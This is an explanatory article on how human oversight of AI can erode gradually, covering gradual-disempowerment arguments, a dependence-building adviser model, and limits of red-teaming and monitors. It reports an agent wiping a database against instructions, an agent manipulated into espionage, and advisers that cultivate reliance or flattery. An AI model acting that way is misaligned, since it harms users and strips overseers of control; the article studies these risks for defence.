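# Defences against the gradual loss of human oversight of AI

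## What human oversight of AI is, and how it can fade without an attack

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to see what an AI system does, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop or change it. Lawmakers and companies rely on it to deal with errors that testing misses, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. People can lose this ability suddenly, for instance when an intruder takes over a system, or slowly, through many small changes that each remove a little human judgement from the work. Gradual erosion of oversight is this slow loss when no attacker causes it.

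AI agents have made the problem more pressing. A chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, whereas an AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For example, it may read files, write a program, run it and send the result to a customer, with or without a person's approval at each step. Agents produce work faster than people can read it, so companies also use monitors. A monitor is an automated system, often an AI model, that checks another AI system's actions or outputs and blocks the suspicious ones or passes them to a person. Monitors can support human oversight but cannot replace it, because someone still has to be able to tell whether the monitor is right.

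### The parts of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a loop. An overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, intervenes if necessary, and then watches the effect. Their running example is a tool that marks suspected bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, and corrects the report. On a longer timescale, a safety officer looks for patterns in the tool's errors over many cases, and a clinical lead can suspend its use.

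To monitor an AI system, overseers must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still feasible with the time and resources available. For example, a radiologist who spots an AI tool's error can't correct it without the authority to change the report. Even with that authority, a radiologist who sees only the tool's final score probably won't spot the error.

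Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. At the least demanding level, people take over when the system fails. Above that, they catch its errors, and at the highest level, people and the system together do better than either alone. This standard is sensible but hard to apply where serious failures are rare, because a year without harm is likely even if the overseer has stopped checking.

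They define oversight as a deliberate activity, whereas the definition at the start of this section concerns an ability. The difference matters for slow decline because the activity can continue after the ability has gone, with reviewers still clicking "approve". Gaube and colleagues call such oversight symbolic and warn that it creates an illusion of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also warns that an organisation may keep a human expert in the chain merely to absorb liability for outcomes that the expert cannot control.

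### Attacks and erosion compared

A discrete attack is a single harmful event with an identifiable start and an identifiable actor, human or AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an espionage campaign in which an allegedly state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into carrying out much of the operation. The term also covers harm done without malice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped a company's live database although its instructions forbade any changes. An investigator can still identify the system and the command that wiped the data.

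| | Discrete attack | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person, group or AI system that one can name | Many people making ordinary decisions |
| Onset | A first act that one can date, at least afterwards | No agreed starting point |
| Visibility | Often hidden at first, then apparent from damage or traces | Each change is in the open; the total is easy to miss |
| Reversibility | Varies: a backup restores a database, but stolen secrets stay stolen | Easy at first, harder as skills, staff and alternatives disappear |

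Reversibility is the hardest of these to judge in advance. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it cut its workforce. Chin and colleagues recount that service then worsened, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Klarna could do this because there were still people to hire. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the opposite extreme on the podcast AXRP (2021), arguing that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other option left, and the system they have built could stop them from taking the work back.

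Most erosion of human oversight falls well short of permanent disempowerment. Under the strict test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets this test.

The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than today's AI systems. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished "Bangs", sudden disasters that end intelligent life, from "Whimpers", in which an advanced future civilisation gradually but irrevocably drifts away from what people value. Bostrom was writing about a whole civilisation's values, not the supervision of machines, and classed badly programmed superintelligence as a Bang. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied the slow version to AI. Machine learning is better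 at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as less reported crime, than what people actually want, such as less crime. People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually the corrections become too complex for human reasoning and they automate those too. Throughout this, people may be getting richer, and there may be no single point at which they agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano also described a sudden ending, in which AI systems that seek influence first make themselves useful and then fail together in a crisis, so the slow process can lead to the sudden one. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors gave the slow process its current name, gradual disempowerment, and extended the idea to the economy, culture and the state.

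### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Gradual erosion is a process that may lead to that state, or may stop or reverse first. Not all researchers define loss of control this way, and their definitions differ most over gradual cases.

Stix and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research compared two prominent definitions of loss of control. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, only the first definition covers the wiped database.

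To find out what researchers have in mind, they reviewed 130 works and kept the 12 scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted outcomes into three degrees. "Deviation" is harm that people can easily contain and that falls below a threshold of about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is grave, and containing it is costly but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

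Gradual erosion has no natural place on this scale because there is no single event whose damage can be estimated. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature. But elsewhere in their report they call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when control was lost. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, access and permission to cause a disaster if something triggers it. People can create this state by misjudging a system or by giving it more freedom to keep up with competitors. If no disaster has followed yet, loss of control is "suspended". On this account, erosion mostly happens before the disaster.

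However, Stix and colleagues treat a malfunction as necessary for loss of control, whether the system pursues the wrong goals or breaks. This mostly excludes cases in which every system works as designed and people still lose control over the direction of events.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the freedom to revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to handle what happens in the environment; and subordinate parts that work towards the goals. When any of these fails, some control is lost, even if no AI system gains any. They write that humanity as a whole can lose control through an accumulation of local and often rational delegations.

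Their definition is broad enough that a person who misses a train has lost some control. A government therefore cannot use it to decide when to start its emergency plan. But it does prevent the mistake of treating all delegation as loss of control. A delivery company still controls whether parcels arrive, even though it does not steer its drivers' trucks. Delegation starts to erode oversight when the company can no longer check the deliveries or change the arrangement.

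### Where oversight fades

In the most familiar case, oversight fades because individual reviewers become less effective. People are bad at watching passively for long stretches. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says that attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and they lose skills as they rely on automation and practise less (deskilling).

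An organisation can lose oversight even if its reviewers stay alert, because it decides what they see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) examines handoff, the transfer of significant decision-making power from people to AI systems, inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Staff there review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have checked it first. The volume of output pushes staff either to approve it without properly checking it or to hand the reviewing to more agents.

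Human review can also fail in ordinary companies. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that reportedly came from a generative AI tool. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The case shows that a formal approval process can involve little actual review, but not whether this one was ever more thorough.

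At the level of society, mistakes are corrected by courts, regulators, elections and markets rather than by a designated reviewer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how individually reasonable delegations to AI could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. Organisations that each supervise their own systems carefully may also share the same blind spots, because many of them rely on the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to large language models in late 2025.

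### One team, one year

In an invented example, six engineers maintain the payment software of a mid-sized retailer. In January they start using an AI agent, and a person approves every action it takes. The engineers wrote most of the code themselves. They can see each step, know what it should look like, and occasionally refuse one.

By April the agent is sending hundreds of requests a day, nearly all to open a file or run a test, and the engineers notice that they are approving them without reading. They decide to approve by category. The agent may read, test and edit freely outside the payment module, but work on payments or the database still needs a person's approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving by habit. The decision is a good one because fewer requests leave the engineers more attention for the important ones, but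 they also no longer see the routine work that taught them what the agent's normal behaviour looks like.

In August the company is running several agents, which produce more than six people can read. The team adds a monitor that checks each change, flags the risky ones and writes a daily summary. In a month's trial it catches mistakes that tired engineers had missed, so refusing to use it would have made the software worse. But the engineers now judge a description of the work, and their screens don't show when the summary has left something out.

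By December, two of the original engineers have left. Their replacement is excellent at directing agents, which is now the job. When the monitor flags a change to how the software calculates refunds, nobody on the team can tell whether the flag or the change is mistaken, so they ask another agent. They have the same authority as in January and could still switch everything off. But they can no longer do the work unaided, and the retailer cannot wait weeks for them to relearn it.

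Some experimental evidence supports this last step. Chin and colleagues report randomised trials in which people worked on exercises with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. These participants solved 57% of fraction problems in the test, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. Fraction problems are very different from payment software, so the trials are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

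Managers have always relied on summaries of work they could not do themselves, but they can ask human subordinates whether they understand why something matters, and correct them in conversation. Those subordinates have also absorbed their profession's standards and the organisation's unwritten knowledge. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that none of this is reliably available with an AI agent, so people delegating to one have to spell out their reasons beforehand, in a form they can later check.

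Another reply is that losing some skills does no harm. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that matches have made people better at lighting fires. That holds as long as nobody needs the old skill to tell whether the new method is working. The engineers on the payment team did need it, because they would have used their knowledge of how refunds should work to check the agents.

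## Arguments that competition and convenience erode oversight

The payment team chose each step itself, and for most of the year it could have gone back. Theorists have suggested two main reasons why a whole society might keep taking such steps and then find that it can't go back. The first is that competition puts organisations that keep people in charge at a disadvantage, and the second is that delegation is convenient even where nobody is competing.

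### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out their argument as six claims. In simplified form:

1. Society's large systems, such as the economy, culture and the state, currently produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
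3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both forms of control weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case to survive.

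People exercise explicit control when they vote, choose what to buy, or strike. Implicit control is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders. Employers pay wages because they need workers, who then spend the money on what they want. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Culture has a similar limit, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could remove that limit if they were able to keep such an ideology alive.

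This gives people the power to stop or change things when they dislike the result, though little of it is oversight in the narrow sense of checking a machine's work.

The closest existing test of the third claim is the "rentier state", whose government is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can act more independently of their citizens and use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. This is evidence that a government's dependence on its citizens matters. However, rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, so they test only part of the claim.

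The argument can lead to two quite different conclusions. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy or the state is going. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly if AI replaces most human work. Absolute disempowerment also requires that nobody with money or authority protects people's basic supplies.

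### Four pressures on employers

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would push companies towards AI even if nobody wanted the overall result. The most direct is competition. A company whose staff approve every investment and supplier decides more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide. If the AI's decisions are also better, the cautious company may go out of business. AI is also easier to scale, because a company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a new accountant needs years of training.

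Gaps in regulation add to the pressure. Employers have to pay their staff a minimum wage, keep them safe and pay taxes on their work, while using AI carried few equivalent costs when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. People also stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to replace human workers, which can happen before AI is able to do the job. If a law firm expects AI to draft its contracts in five years, it has little reason to train junior lawyers in drafting, and students have little reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

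The change could start before AI agents replace people outright. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in those teams have largely given up their own judgement, and the teams still outperform people working without AI, more and more important work would reflect values that those people would not have brought to it.

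*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the loss of oversight would be hard to reverse. Once AI-run operations set the pace of business, companies would need still more AI to keep up. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure would risk a collapse, and people would no longer have the skills to take over.

One weakness of this argument is its assumption that human oversight costs a company more than it saves. Klarna went back to hiring people because its service had become worse, so keeping people involved can also be good business. The pressure to remove people is strongest where AI works well enough that customers don't miss the human checks, or where the harm from mistakes falls on someone else.

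### The production web

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, take the competitive argument to its extreme. They classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable, and one category covers harms for which no single group is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People could reverse that damage, but Critch and Russell then tell a fictional story in which people can't reverse the harm.

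In the story, companies adopt software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it run their departments. Living standards rise, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so nearly all of them either automate fully or close. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to supply one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

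By this time the companies leave few records that a person could follow, so audits reveal little. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The software learned its goals by imitating human executives, and pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The web of companies gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs, and shutting it down would at best bring decades of hardship.

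Critch and Russell's scenario has four steps. First, AI spreads while it is useful. Second, competition leads companies to automate and to prefer automated trading partners. Third, people fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, the resulting web of automated companies has no economic reason to protect human well-being.

The preference for automated partners adds to the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Waiting for human approval slows a company down and makes it a worse supplier and customer, so it can lose business even to firms outside its own market. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a later version of the story, in which some executives recognise the danger and try to bring back human oversight, but their shareholders revolt when profits fall behind those of fully automated competitors.

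However, the web is self-sufficient only economically. Owners, courts and governments would still have legal power over the companies, so the scenario also depends on their acting too late. Critch and Russell compare the web to the oil industry, which people built and now find very difficult to regulate or shut down. The comparison makes a long delay plausible. But oil companies still need human workers and customers, which gives governments leverage they would not have over the web.

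### Lost resilience, then a trigger

In both of these accounts the economy keeps running while people lose influence over it, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a collapse. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes human extinction or permanent decline. The usual example is a superintelligent AI system that pursues the wrong goal and takes over whatever resources it needs. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover, until some event sets off an irreversible collapse.

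In the decisive hypothesis, one system reaches almost everything at once, and nothing slows it down. In the accumulative hypothesis, many unrelated AI systems each disturb one part of society. These disturbances make one another worse, and each one leaves society less able to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an invented scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments monitor citizens who no longer trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

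Her account also explains how a society could seem to be coping until shortly before it fails, and it connects gradual erosion to discrete attacks. The cyberattack in her scenario does so much damage because earlier changes had removed the trust and spare capacity people needed to recover from it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

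### Convenience, and a model of advice

People may also hand over decisions when no competitor forces them to. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Krook argues that people will let AI decide more as it becomes smarter, until deciding for themselves would only give them worse results. Institutions would then come to prefer the AI's decisions, and people would lose skills such as critical thinking. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to manage another person's affairs. Krook states openly that the argument assumes AI will keep improving and people will respond by delegating more.

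Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models part of this idea mathematically. In the model, an AI adviser can only send messages, which a person is free to ignore. In each round, the person either does what the adviser recommends or what they would have done anyway. The share of behaviour that follows the advice is ε. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone.

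Reliance changes from one round to the next:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε(t) + η × (1 − ε(t))

Here δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades, and η (eta) is how strongly the latest message builds it. A flattering message, for example, has a high η. The disempowerment index measures what the person has lost by round t:

Dis(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V_beh(t)]

Oberman proves that this equals two kinds of loss minus a credit:

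Dis(t) = L_disp(t) + L_chan(t) − E[Ben(t)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The round of the interaction, starting from 0 |
| Dis(t) | The disempowerment index: the person's loss of power by round t |
| x₀ and x(t) | The person's situation at the start and in round t |
| u₀ | The person's original preferences, which give every outcome a score; all the values below use them |
| γ (gamma) | How much each round counts compared with the one before it; all the values below are totals over future rounds, weighted in this way |
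| V_alone(x) | The most value the person could obtain from situation x onwards with no adviser |
| V_beh(t) | The most value the person can obtain from round t onwards, given how the adviser actually behaves and with reliance fixed at its current level |
| E[…] | The average over all the ways the interaction could have gone |
| W(t) | The value the person can guarantee from round t onwards whatever the adviser says, with reliance fixed at its current level |
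| L_disp(t) | Displacement, the average of V_alone(x₀) − V_alone(x(t)): advice has already left the person in a worse situation |
| L_chan(t) | Channel loss, the average of V_alone(x(t)) − W(t): the person can guarantee less because part of their behaviour now follows the adviser |
| Ben(t) | Benevolence credit, V_beh(t) − W(t): what the person regains because the actual adviser is better than the worst possible one |

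The index is what the person could have achieved alone at the start minus what they can expect to achieve now, so it is negative if the adviser is helpful enough.

The main result concerns an adviser that developers reward for users' approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. The second option gets less approval immediately. But by assumption, people who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so it gets more approval in every later round. Whether these later gains exceed the initial loss depends on how long the relationship lasts.

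In Oberman's numerical example, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units in each later round, with every round counting 95% as much as the one before. These later gains total about 0.097 units in a 15-round session, too little to make building dependence worthwhile, but about 0.102 units in a 16-round session, which is enough. If sessions had no limit, Oberman's formulas imply that the best strategy would be to build dependence for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour followed the advice, and then stop. The numbers are invented, but the general result is that the same reward can produce a harmless adviser in short relationships and a manipulative one in long relationships.

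Suppose a company checks at launch that no single message can shift a person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every message passes this check by definition, even while reliance rises. A fixed cap on reliance limits the channel loss, though Oberman's general guarantee is informative only for caps below 1 − γ, which is 5% in the example. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the reason to build dependence. Neither the cap nor the resets undo harm the person has already suffered.

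The model rests on strong assumptions:

- The person's preferences never change, and neither do their skills.
- The adviser can recommend anything that the person could have done alone.
- The adviser finds the strategy that earns the most approval over time.
- Reliance doesn't fade during the interaction. Oberman needs this for the exact stopping point and the session limit, but not for the index.
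- The person never uses advice to form a plan of their own, such as guessing from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead.

The last assumption matters most for oversight because it rules out what a good overseer does. In the numerical example, both the helpful message and the dependence-building message recommend an option that the person considers worthless. The example therefore assumes that reliance is harmful, and shows only the conditions under which the adviser would encourage it.

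### Resistance and coordination

One objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide into disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make things worse. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI in 2023. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

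Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. Cooperation is also easier because there are few leading AI companies and states, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Davidson therefore suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later.

The best reply is that people can see a problem and still fail to agree on a solution. A contributor to the forum discussion *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* gives the example of climate change, where broad scientific agreement has not led to enough action. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, adds that the parties must divide the gains from cooperation, and there is no clearly correct way to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest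 less effective.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The historical cases make a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely, but they don't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which people's expectations about AI could set off before the most advanced systems exist.

### Checks between institutions

Institutions might keep one another in line even if no single group stops the loss of oversight. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this influence works in both directions. Tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape law and culture. But many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the case supports both sides.

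Their more original reply is that a remedy in one system can shift the burden to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem. But citizens lose some of the economic influence they had when the government depended on their taxes, and the government gains influence over them because they now depend on its payments. Likewise, a government that protects people from harmful AI-made media also gains power over what they see.

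Davidson proposes that the state give everyone money once, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody would depend on a new payment each year. Kulveit replies that investments are safe only as long as the state enforces property rights, so people would still depend on the state. Another participant adds that people without jobs may starve if they lose their savings, whereas workers can still earn a living.

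Davidson also asks why the economy, culture and the state, which start out healthy, wouldn't help keep one another healthy. The co-author answers that they could easily weaken one another instead. This is true, but it is a much weaker claim than that decline would reinforce itself, and neither side has measured which effect is stronger.

### AI systems that warn their users

Several critics think the danger would mostly disappear if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one critic doubts that disempowerment could go so far if each AI system followed its designers' intentions at little extra cost, because people who disliked where things were heading could ask their AI what to do about it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that "corrigible"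 AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Davidson goes further and says people might gain effective control by giving decisions to aligned AI, since it could be more competent and less selfish than they are.

Steve Byrnes, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, was undecided but suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that satisfies people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. People may prefer an adviser that doesn't challenge their cherished beliefs, much as political leaders often listen to bad advisers today.

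Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had no part in shaping. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship. A co-author expects safe AI to perform worse than unsafe AI. If so, competition could stop people from using safe AI even after researchers had worked out how to build it. Another worry, raised in the discussion of AI representatives, is that AI advisers will become good enough to help people defend their interests only when AI is also good enough to disempower most of them.

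Davidson tried to make the best case for the opposing view, in which users prefer AI that flatters them and companies stop offering truthful AI because its answers make the companies look bad. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought that companies and their employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. Oberman's model supports the worry about flattery, although a critic could fairly object that an adviser trained to win approval isn't aligned. Alignment would therefore help a great deal, but only if aligned systems were available early and cheap enough to compete, and if users listened to them.

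### Owners of capital

Davidson's main economic objection is that people would still own the companies. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. Davidson therefore expects a small group of people to become extremely powerful, while humanity as a whole keeps control. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

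Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is not enough to keep power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit adds that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government uses it.

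Another participant objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

The two sides predict similar outcomes for most people. Davidson agrees that citizens whose work has no economic value could lose their influence over the state. The sides disagree about whether a small elite could still change course, and whether it would do so for anyone else's benefit.

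### Slow and uneven adoption

Jedlička also criticises the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls its companies. Early choices can also lead to lasting differences between countries, as happened with railway gauges in the nineteenth century. Some societies might therefore keep people in charge of important decisions and set an example for the rest.

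Kulveit and colleagues reply that restraint could be self-defeating. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. This argument depends on the advantage from AI being large and lasting, and on cautious countries being unable to protect themselves by working together.

Slow adoption is consistent with a theory of gradual change. It gives institutions time to adapt and lets people compare places that delegate a lot to AI with places that don't. But it also gives people more time to lose skills and get used to each new step. Employers may stop training people as soon as they expect automation, so human expertise can decline even where AI arrives late.

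### Likelihood and speed

These arguments show that a serious loss of human control is possible without an attacker or a power-seeking AI system, and they identify the steps that would lead to it. They can't establish how likely it is or how fast it would happen, and existing estimates vary enormously. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of human extinction through a gradual loss of control at an additional 50%, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave about a 40% chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. These figures describe different outcomes, and neither comes from a measured rate of change.

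In a long argument, small differences in how likely each step seems can greatly change how likely the conclusion is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path. The conclusion of Kulveit and colleagues depends on five of their six claims, since what the fourth describes would only make matters worse. If each of the five had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 59% chance. At 70% each, it would have a 17% chance.

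Researchers also lack an agreed definition of what they are estimating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open question how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement of people, and where the tipping points lie. The starting point is also disputed. In *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic doubts that today's institutions are organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that these institutions serve people fairly well, but they would still need a baseline to show that AI was making things worse.

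## Why defences built for single attacks can miss slow change

People who defend AI systems also need a baseline, because many of their tools compare what is happening now with what is normal. In a red-team test, specialists try to defeat a system's safeguards or make it misbehave. An alarm alerts staff when a measurement crosses a set limit. Incident reports record what went wrong so that others can learn from it, and a shutdown plan sets out who will stop a system and how.

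All of these defences work best against a single attack. They depend on an event to detect, an actor to stop, a stable baseline, and a responder unaffected by the problem, and gradual erosion of oversight can remove all four.

### No event to detect

In the invented example of the retailer's payment team, every step was sensible, and the engineers would have had no reason to declare an emergency on any day of the year. An incident report needs a date and a description of the harm, and they would have had neither.

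Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call this gap "trajectory neglect". Safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, so they underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. In their hypothetical example, a person keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer who checked any one of them would pass it. But over many sessions, the chatbot may learn which explanations the person accepts and make other explanations harder for them to consider.

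Slow harm is hard to see partly because it leaves little to inspect. An investigator can't copy a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement the way they can copy a dangerous answer. Causes are also hard to separate, since someone who becomes lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial in which the kind of chatbot use researchers assigned made no significant difference to people's wellbeing. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but researchers can't tell from the trial whether the extra use was the cause. Researchers studying slow change must also choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, whereas a test of single answers usually has an obvious target.

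Much of this argument is an analogy with social media, which Li and colleagues present as a guide to what researchers should investigate. Their main practical point, which doesn't depend on the analogy, is that when a company finds no unacceptable answers in a sample, it has learned something about the answers but very little about the effects of a year's use.

Red teams leave a similar gap when they test automated monitors but not human reviewers. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to find out what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by November 2026 nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. A company could therefore get the same red-team result in January and December while its reviewers steadily got worse.

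### No actor to stop

Security staff usually respond to an attack by identifying the attacker and cutting off their access. In the payment team, that would mean stopping the engineer who proposed approval by category, or the one who installed the monitor. Both were dealing with a real overload, which would return if the company simply reversed their decisions.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for research into more ordinary causes: time pressure, workflow incentives, managers' targets and liability rules. These can gradually weaken people's practical capacity to question, override and audit AI. Security teams rarely have authority over any of these causes. Capability thresholds don't detect the decline either, because they measure the AI system's abilities rather than those of the people overseeing it.

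Without a culprit, it is also unclear whose job it is to respond. Li and colleagues point out that a failure with a clear record is easier to assign to a team. If reviewers are approving too much because they have too little time, the remedy may be to slow down the agents or hire more reviewers. Either would cost money and delay work, and the person asking for it could not point to any damage.

### A baseline that moves

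The previous day's behaviour is a reasonable guide to what is normal when an attack lasts an hour, but not when a decline lasts years, because that behaviour is already part of the decline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that human control may decrease so subtly that people don't notice until they have already given up their authority. It suggests borrowing methods from long-term studies and time-series forecasting.

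The simplest such method is to test the reviewers repeatedly and compare the results with a fixed starting point.

### Illustration: reviewers who miss one more error each month

In an invented example, a company plants 100 errors in its reviewers' work every month and counts how many they catch. They catch 90 at first, and the underlying figure then falls by 1 a month. Results also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3, so a single result of 87 or 93 would be unremarkable. The company sets its alarm at a drop of 9 to avoid reacting to every bad month.

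If the company measures the drop from the previous month, the decline alone will never set off the alarm, because the underlying drop is never more than 1. Chance will occasionally set it off, in about 3% of months during the decline and just under 2% when nothing is wrong. Staff who investigate will find little unusual about that month. After 20 months the reviewers are catching only 70 errors, but the alarm is no more likely to go off than it was at the start.

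If the company measures from the original 90, the underlying figure reaches the alarm level of 81 in month 9.

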